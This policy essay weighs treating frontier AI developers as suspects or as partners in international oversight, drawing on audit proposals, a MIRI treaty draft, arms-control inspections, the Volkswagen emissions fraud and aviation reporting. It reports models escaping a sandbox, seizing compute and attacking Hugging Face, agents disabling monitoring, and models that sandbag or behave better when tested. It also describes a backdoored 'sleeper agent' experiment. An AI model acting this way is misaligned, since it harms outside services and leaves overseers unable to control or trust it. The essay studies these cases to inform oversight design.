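# AI Developers as Suspects or as Partners in International AI Oversight

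## Who is overseen, by whom, and what each approach assumes

Under international oversight of advanced AI, several governments would act through a common body to check or assist the companies that build the most capable AI models. No body has the power to inspect those companies worldwide, but researchers have drafted many designs for one. Some of the pressure comes from the industry's own employees. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to a report on automated AI research by the Washington think tank IFP. Whoever builds an oversight body will have to decide whether to presume that the companies may cheat and check them as an arms inspector checks a state, or to work alongside them on a safety problem that nobody has solved.

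Suppose a company trains a new model and writes to the international overseer that the model is safe to release. The company attaches a summary of its own tests, in which the model could not help a novice make a pathogen and never tried to escape its test environment.

An official who suspects an honest mistake will want to redo some of this work and add to it. She asks for direct access to several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. She also asks for the full written argument that the model is safe, records of past incidents, and time with the staff who ran the tests. Mostly she is looking for a gap between what the company tested and what it will run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several such gaps. A company can leave one without lying. It may test its flagship product carefully while a riskier version runs on its internal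 systems, or it may test the right version and later loosen a filter or connect a new tool, after which the old results no longer apply.

Officials who suspect a company of lying learn little from rerunning tests on a model the company chose. They first want proof that the model they were given is the one customers will get, which Brundage and colleagues propose to establish by comparing statistical signatures of the two. They ask how the company has used its computing hardware, because a large training run takes many chips, and chips with no recorded job may have trained an undeclared model. They want access to the model's internal workings, partly to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). They also want logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and the authority to investigate anything that worries them.

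The two lists overlap, and the same finding can raise both suspicions. A company that cannot account for all its computing may have lost track of its own activities, or it may be misleading the auditor. Ruling out deception takes much longer than checking for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much an audit can establish. Audits at the lower two levels take from a few weeks to some months, and they can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. Ruling out deliberate deception requires the upper two levels, which take years and culminate in what they call "treaty-grade" confirmation. In January 2026 they judged that neither of the upper levels was yet technically or organisationally feasible.

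### The parties, the dangers and two kinds of question

A developer, also called a "lab", is a company or other organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about which models count as "most capable". Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the best. Treaty drafters mostly prefer to count the arithmetic operations used in training, since computing hardware is physical and comes from few suppliers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. EU law uses the higher figure. An overseer using the lower one would have to deal with many small firms and university groups as well as the few best-known companies.

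An international overseer is any body that checks or assists developers on behalf of several states. It need not be a new agency. Scholefield and colleagues would give the job to a network of national AI safety institutes, with authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable.

The two main dangers that concern such a body are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people or states deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a gang has a model write attack software. In loss of control, an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and users. For example, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of an internal sandbox (a sealed test environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

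The grounds for suspecting a developer depend partly on the type of danger. In a case of misuse, the developer may be the culprit or may be building a weapon for its own government, and if so, it will know. In a case of loss of control, the developer is among the victims and may understand what happened no better than the overseer does. There can still be reason to suspect it, because a company can see warning signs of losing control and keep quiet about them.

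An audit usually includes both verification, which checks whether a stated claim is true, and evaluation, which examines what a system can do and how it behaves. If a developer reports that its model failed most of a set of biology questions, an auditor can verify the report from the logs. Evaluating whether the model could help somebody build a weapon is much harder. Scholefield and colleagues relay the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a non-expert make a bioweapon. Evaluators also cannot list in advance all the ways a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

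A developer's claim that its model is safe is hard to verify. The overseer can confirm that the developer ran the tests it described, on the model it described, and got the results it reported. Whether those tests were enough is a scientific question, and even an honest developer may not know the answer. There is also disagreement over who should have to produce the evidence. Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous before they can act. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

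### From the treaty down to the model

The example had one overseer dealing directly with one company, but in practice a government stands between them. Treaties bind states, states regulate companies, and companies are responsible for models they do not fully understand.

Suppose a treaty forbids training above some compute threshold without an audit. A government signs it and passes a law, its regulator collects reports from the companies, and the government tells the overseer that all is well. The government is relying on the companies, and the companies are relying on their tests. The information can be wrong at any stage, with or without intent to deceive. The government may be running a secret military project, or it may not know what is happening in its data centres. A company may hide a training run from its regulator, or may have miscounted the operations. Its managers may pass on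 in good faith a report that a hurried team has tidied up. A model may also behave better in tests than in use without anyone at the company knowing.

In the literature on treaties, the party under suspicion is usually a state rather than a developer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments do better to check on both foreign and domestic actors than to rely on their goodwill. Many of the mechanisms it covers would also be useful to a national regulator. An overseer might work well with a company's engineers and still have to deal with a government that rival states do not believe.

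An overseer cannot learn everything it needs by testing publicly available AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists what such tests miss: large disinformation or hacking operations run on private systems, unsafe research inside a company, and how a developer trained its model. To check these, the overseer must either rely on someone's word or get inside access.

### The two jobs of the nuclear agency

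The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, has for decades treated those it oversees both as suspects and as partners. Its safeguards check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares what it holds, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. Safeguards allow for the possibility that the state is lying, although before 1991 they failed to expose Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency's safety work helps operators avoid accidents. It publishes standards and, when a government invites it, sends experienced engineers to review how staff run a plant. These reviewers assume that everyone at the plant wants to prevent an accident. AI overseers lack the kind of knowledge that both jobs rely on. Physicists agree on how much plutonium makes a bomb, and a reactor's designers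 can explain how it works.

### Two sets of assumptions

Adversarial verification means checking compliance on the assumption that the inspected party may be deceiving the inspector. A cooperative partnership rests on a different assumption about developers, who share information and staff time with the overseer to find and fix safety problems.

| | Adversarial verification | Cooperative partnership |
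|---|---|---|
| What the developer knows | More than it tells | Not much more than the overseer about how the model will behave |
| What the developer wants | To stay ahead of its rivals, if need be by breaking the rules | To avoid an accident that would hurt it too |
| What information is missing | Facts that the developer holds back, such as an undeclared training run or a bad test result | Facts that nobody has yet, such as an ability that no one thought to test |
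| Typical failure | A false or incomplete declaration | A hazard that everybody overlooked |

The row on missing information probably matters most for the design of an overseer. An inspector with enough access can find a fact that somebody is hiding, but if nobody knows the fact, somebody has to do the research, most likely with the help of the people who built the model.

A real developer rarely fits entirely in one column. It may know hour by hour how it used its chips but have only a rough idea of what the resulting model can do. Its staff may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still soften a report that would delay a launch. An overseer could therefore reasonably distrust a company's account of its computing while working closely with it on how its model behaves.

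### What exists in December 2026

The oversight governments have built so far is mostly cooperative and mostly domestic. Scholefield and colleagues count the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU as having set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. These institutes test models largely by agreement with the developer. Private evaluators who want inside access to a company also need its consent, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of their contracts. IFP wants Congress to give the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and companies directly.

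Some jurisdictions have binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest models on behalf of 27 states, is probably the closest thing to an international overseer. Its authority covers only the EU market, and no worldwide inspectorate covers the rest.

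The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, had held a first AI dialogue by late September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

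Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Neither side described any way of checking what the other does, and neither account covers the November round of the dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. So far, the governments have announced an exchange of methods and a channel for warnings, both of which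 rely on each side sharing information voluntarily.

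## The case for treating developers as suspects

The information exchanges governments have arranged so far work only if nobody has a strong reason to lie. Advocates of inspection think AI developers will often have one.

Suppose ten companies promise not to train a model above a certain size until they understand the risks better. Nine keep the promise, but the tenth trains its model in secret and has the best product on the market a year later. The nine have lost money without gaining any safety, because the dangerous model exists anyway. Countries face the same problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think the next country would probably need a couple of years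 if the US and China stopped together and left everyone else free to continue.

Promises do little to help, because rivals cannot see one another's work. From the street, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Rivals learn nothing when a company says it is keeping the agreement, because a cheat would say the same. Ten companies that would all prefer to keep the agreement may therefore break it, each fearing that another already has. Scher and colleagues expect governments to reason this way about computer chips, with Beijing and Washington each assuming that the other is hiding some.

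An honest developer can benefit from an inspector who doesn't take its word, because the inspector can credibly tell others what the company can't. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar commercial benefit. Without outside checks, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. Checks give the careful company a result it can show to customers, insurers and, if something goes wrong, a court.

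On this view, an overseer should treat every developer as a suspect, which implies nothing about any particular firm. Listed companies are audited every year, and nobody takes the audit as an accusation. If an overseer inspected only the developers it distrusted, every inspection would be a public insult, and the overseer would have to judge the character of managers who may be gone in a year. A general rule also makes a refusal informative. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

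### When cheating pays

How likely does detection have to be before cheating stops being worthwhile? Call the gain from a successful violation G, the penalty for a caught cheat P, and the chance of detection d. Assume that a caught cheat pays the penalty and also loses the gain. A developer that cheats then has a 1 − d chance of gaining G and a d chance of losing P, so on average it can expect

(1 − d) × G − d × P.

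A developer that complies gets zero from the violation. Compliance pays at least as well when the expression above is zero or less, which happens when

d ≥ G / (G + P).

Take a violation worth $2 billion. The required chance of detection depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty, on top of losing the gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $8 billion | 20% |
| $600 million | about 77% |
| $10 million | about 99.5% |
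| $1 million | about 99.95% |

An overseer needs to catch only one cheat in five if the penalty is $8 billion, but at least 1,999 in 2,000 if the penalty is $1 million.

Actual penalties are near the bottom of the table. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The fine applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own safety framework. The bill allowed ten times as much before it was amended, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the largest fine. The EU's AI Act goes further, letting the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model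 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that is the $600 million in the table.

The comparison is a little unfair to California. Most breaches of SB 53, such as a late incident report, would earn a developer far less than $2 billion. The figure better fits a company that hides a failed safety test to keep its main product on sale. Fines can also add up, although reaching $8 billion would take 8,000 violations at the maximum fine.

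This condition assumes that a caught cheat loses its gain. If the cheat keeps the money, the condition becomes d ≥ G / P. An $8 billion penalty then deters only if the chance of detection is at least 25%, and a $1 million penalty cannot deter at all, since even a developer certain to be caught would come out $1,999 million ahead. California's Attorney General seems to have understood this when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he sued under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and asked for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He also asked the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more than the fines.

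P should include lost customers and resignations as well as fines, so real companies are easier to deter than the table indicates. But deterrence depends on what managers believe d to be, and managers under pressure may be optimistic. The formula fails if the prize is a decisive lead over a rival state or a system that nobody can switch off, because nobody can put a number on G and there may be no one left who can impose P. The overseer then has to stop the violation before it succeeds.

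### An agreement drafted on the assumption of cheating

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for this extreme case. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could wipe out humanity. Their agreement, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they suggest a series of smaller steps towards the full agreement. The draft is useful even to readers who reject the halt, because it is an unusually complete example of oversight without trust.

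The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. A technical body under the council would coordinate the inspections.

The draft's central ban covers training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the draft's limit. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on computing alone would become useless fairly soon.

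A company that wanted to train a smaller model, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would first have to report its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only training techniques from an approved list. The technical body could demand copies of the half-trained model during the run and order a pause if it saw something worrying. Training runs below 10²² operations would be unrestricted.

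Developers could escape these measures by training somewhere else, so governments would have to declare their chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility. Each government would submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed. The drafters chose the size limit with the training limits in mind. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

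Inspectors would continuously monitor the declared sites, using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and could rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The US and China could also place auditors inside selected organisations, including former AI labs, and interview researchers who used to work on subjects the agreement now forbids. Each country would run its own intelligence effort too.

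Under the draft, a government that suspected another of cheating would first question it. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Insiders could also raise suspicions. The draft cancels any non-disclosure contract that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and it offers asylum to informants and their families.

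If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the offending chips. That member would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the council would review them afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters as it left.

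These provisions change every term in the formula for a developer. The chip register and the informants raise the chance of detection, the penalty can include losing the data centre, and early intervention is meant to prevent any gain.

However, the procedure has a serious gap, because the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. The council decides by consensus, and they are its only two members at first. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. MIRI's version is weakest against the two countries with the most advanced developers. If one of them refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its intelligence services and, in the worst case, air strikes.

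### Who inspected whom in earlier treaties

Parts of the draft have been standard practice in arms control for decades. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using the arms control database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. When two states made a treaty, they inspected each other 95% of the time. When many states made one, they gave the job to an institution in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. Two governments can keep track of each other's inspectors, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate, and countries find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politics.

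The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the classic two-party case. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked every truck that came out, while their Soviet counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh a truck and sometimes X-ray it, but Scher and colleagues point out that they could not go inside the factory. This was enough for missiles, which are large and have to leave by the gate, but a trained model can be sent out through a cable. Watching a data centre from its perimeter would give some clues, such as its power use and heat, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors would probably need to get inside.

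Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The researchers recommend the same priorities for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing first and visits when something looks wrong. The MIRI draft combines the two traditions. It has a central technical body with cameras and seals, like the nuclear and chemical agencies, but the United States and China would still check each other as they would under a two-party treaty. It also forbids countries to obstruct one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala database come from two-party treaties, so including one in a worldwide agreement would be new.

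The database also suggests a remedy for the gap in the draft. States have tended not to use challenge inspections against suspects backed by a great power, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should not depend on anyone's willingness to make an accusation. They propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically. This would spare governments the embarrassment of accusing one another, but someone would have to set the threshold for an inspection, and the strongest members would presumably want a say in it.

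The record may not fully carry over to AI. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. But the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to decide whether the resulting model is dangerous. People qualified to decide that are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies.

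### The car that passed its test

A product built to pass inspection can fool even an inspector with full access. The usual example is Volkswagen. Robohub's *What does the VW scandal mean for robocars?* (2015) explains that engineers tune an engine's software to balance performance, fuel economy and emissions, and that cutting emissions generally means giving up some of the other two. To avoid this, Volkswagen used software that detected when a car was being tested. Regulators ran cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and the software checked for signs of this, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. It switched on the full emissions controls during tests and relaxed them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

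Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was discovered through road tests, not by repeating the official test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to some diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and got results that did not match the laboratory's. Their report came out in May 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesels for the following year without a proper explanation. For most of that time the regulators could not tell whether Volkswagen had made a mistake or was lying, and the company finally told them because they could keep its cars off the market.

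*When Cars Lie* (Environmental Law Institute, 2017) reports that the fraud affected more than half a million vehicles in the US and cost Volkswagen over $20 billion, and draws the lesson that "deceit is programmable". A penalty of that size should outweigh a $2 billion gain for any company that sees more than a 9% chance of being caught. Volkswagen's managers presumably thought the risk was smaller, or never expected to pay so much. Outside ratings gave no warning. A leading sustainability index listed the company until the scandal broke, and a specialist in such ratings told Fortune (2015) that the data behind them "can be gamed".

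Miles Brundage has applied the Volkswagen example to AI. He led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and founded an institute that campaigns for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception. Brundage and colleagues offer some practical answers in their auditing proposal. They want auditors to run tests in an environment where the developer can neither watch nor interfere, because otherwise it could learn the questions and train its model to answer them. They cite emissions testing in centres run by regulators as one precedent.

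*Your AI knows when it is being tested* (Illingworth, 2026) also compares AI models that behave better under test to Volkswagen's diesel cars. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody at Volkswagen had to write the cheating software, while an AI model may behave better under test without anyone having planned it. In that case, the developer might be fooled as badly as the inspector.

### What suspicion costs

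Inspection puts secrets at risk. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two leading developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and every outsider with deep access could leak more. Under the MIRI draft, some of those outsiders would work for a rival government. The draft's supporters reply that inspectors would read training data under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices or data off the site. Military data centres could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Arms controllers call this managed access: rules that let inspectors settle a question while the host shields unrelated secrets. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" reads the confidential files and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would give it an unfair advantage.

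These precautions protect sensitive information better from careless inspectors than from governments that want it. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the US and Chinese governments so that each can reach its own conclusions. An American developer's inspection results would therefore routinely go to China. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and they accept this one.

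The second cost is money. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous checks able to uncover deception would cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company that might gain $2 billion by cheating, but ruinous for a university group. The halt itself would cost far more than the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, and damage industry and financial markets, but they argue that no government would tolerate a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller has little reason to accept the halt, but could still want inspectors to enforce a milder rule.

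The most awkward objection is that suspects learn to say as little as possible. A company that expects its own words to be used against it will have its lawyers read every safety report and will publish only what the rules require. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own report that AI agents inside the company had managed to disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. A rival's lawyer could easily conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

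Lawmakers can soften this effect. SB 53, for instance, exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Those who favor treating developers as suspects can also point out that developers were withholding information before anyone sued. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, and that it had voluntarily told the public about only 27.

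## The case for treating developers as partners

OpenAI acknowledged to investigators incidents that it had never made public, so someone at the company must have known about them. People who favour partnership want such employees to report incidents while they are still happening. They doubt that employees will do so if the office taking the report is also responsible for punishing their employer.

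An engineer who has spent a year on a model has probably never written down much of what she knows about it. She may know that it does far better on biology questions phrased as homework, or that a monitoring tool drops some of its records when the system is busy. These facts need not be secret. They may never have seemed worth a memo, and she may realize they matter only when an outsider describes the test he is planning, so an inspector can demand every document the developer has and still miss them.

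There is also no finished standard to check a model against. A building inspector can compare wiring with the electrical code, but AI researchers are still working out which tests are informative. In a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The models kept this behavior after the usual safety training, and one training method seemed to teach them to hide it better. An overseer who required that training and then tested the models only with prompts set in 2023 would have passed a sabotaged model. On this view, overseers would do better to join the research than to enforce rules based on outdated findings.

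Part of the problem, however, has known answers. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the recent failures in AI testing came from badly built test environments, and that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. If Thallam is right, an inspector with a checklist could have rejected OpenAI's sandbox before July. The case for partnership is much stronger for assessing how a model behaves than for securing the computers meant to contain it.

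### The bargain Anthropic described

Anthropic already works with the US government in roughly this way. In August 2024 it signed a voluntary agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, to have government staff test its models before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that the company gets help from government specialists in assessing threats and that officials get an early look at the most advanced models.

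Clark called this a "research partnership" and said that Anthropic alone decides whether and when to release a model. If the government's testers found something alarming, they could try to persuade the company, but the agreement gave them no way to stop the release.

Clark also cited the sleeper-agent experiment, arguing that because some risks are hard to test for, the country needs to be able to trust its developers. An official could accept his premise and conclude the opposite, that if tests can't show whether a model is safe, someone other than its developer should be able to block it. Clark himself wanted the government to keep some of its tests private "so that they cannot be gamed by AI developers". He was discussing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he did not trust in the same way, but the precaution makes sense with any developer.

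A year later, American companies no longer made release decisions alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. She says these interventions came with few rules and little transparency. A developer might reasonably prefer a partnership to such interventions, but it might also prefer a clear law.

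### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Clark also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The statement's signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may need more time, but competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

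They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They do not say what the tools should be, who should decide to use them, or what evidence would justify using them, and they do not commit themselves or their employers to anything.

The open letter's vagueness helped it collect signatures from people who disagree with one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers planning to panicking. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants countries to coordinate in ways each can verify, starting with more openness at home about training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Wolfe and several other signatories, and defends the ambiguity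 as necessary to get so many people to sign. In the same piece, Nate Soares of MIRI objects that the letter downplays a danger that could destroy civilisation.

Signing the statement was not much of a rebellion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its language. Most employees did not sign, although several chief scientists did. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google.

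Still, the experts Nolan spoke to say the labs want a neutral party that can verify that a slowdown is really happening and hold every company to the same rules. Suspects don't usually ask to be inspected. The statement is therefore good evidence that many senior developers would help design an inspection system, though it gives rather poor support to the idea that the world could manage without one.

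### A loss that everyone shares

Advocates of partnership also point out that developers would be among the victims of a disaster. According to Axios, Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Developers also have good reason to want their rivals to be careful, because an incident at one company can create trouble for the others. In November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with OpenAI's escaped agents and goes on to incidents involving Anthropic's models.

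A developer may not want to be careful enough. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, and that the hurry adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost everyone else $20 trillion. The company's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which is less than it expects to gain. Everyone else's expected loss is $200 billion. If the managers also think a rival will take the same risk whatever they do, they may not count even the $5 billion as a cost of their own decision.

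A shared danger gives developers a reason to report hazards and help fix them, but not a sufficient reason to stop. Two older industries had similar problems and built institutions to deal with them.

### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

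The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year and promised limited immunity to those who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish a pilot, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

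A pilot, controller or mechanic reports an error to NASA on a form with their name on a strip at the top. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove the strip, stamp it with the date and send it back to the person as proof that they filed the report. NASA keeps a useful account of the error without a record of who made it.

The proof matters if the FAA learns of the error some other way. FAA regulations stop the agency from using the NASA report as evidence, but it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. Under its Advisory Circular 00-46, that finding stands but the FAA waives the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within 10 days and has had no proven violation in the previous five years.

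Crimes and accidents fall outside the scheme, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also does not cover an event that reveals a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. Nobody has adopted these rules for AI, but they translate fairly easily:

| Aviation rule | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| NASA collects the reports, and the FAA punishes | A research institute with no power to fine collects the reports |
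| Staff must report within 10 days | An engineer must report soon after noticing that a model has got round a control |
| Deliberate violations get no waiver | A manager who switches off monitoring to meet a deadline gets no waiver |
| Accidents and crimes are outside the scheme | An attack that reaches another company's systems is outside the scheme |

Under these terms, OpenAI would have had no protection for the Hugging Face incident. Its engineers could have had some protection for an earlier escape that harmed nobody, which is the kind of event an overseer would most want to hear about.

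NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These numbers show that people will use such a scheme, but not how many crashes it has prevented. NASA warns against using them to infer accident trends, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many errors go unreported.

### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

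The American nuclear industry went further and had companies inspect each other. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other utilities. The team watches people work, interviews them, and writes a report that the public does not see. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the system by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how chief executives learned where their plants stood in front of their peers at an annual meeting. Executives found this much harder to dismiss than a regulator's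 letter.

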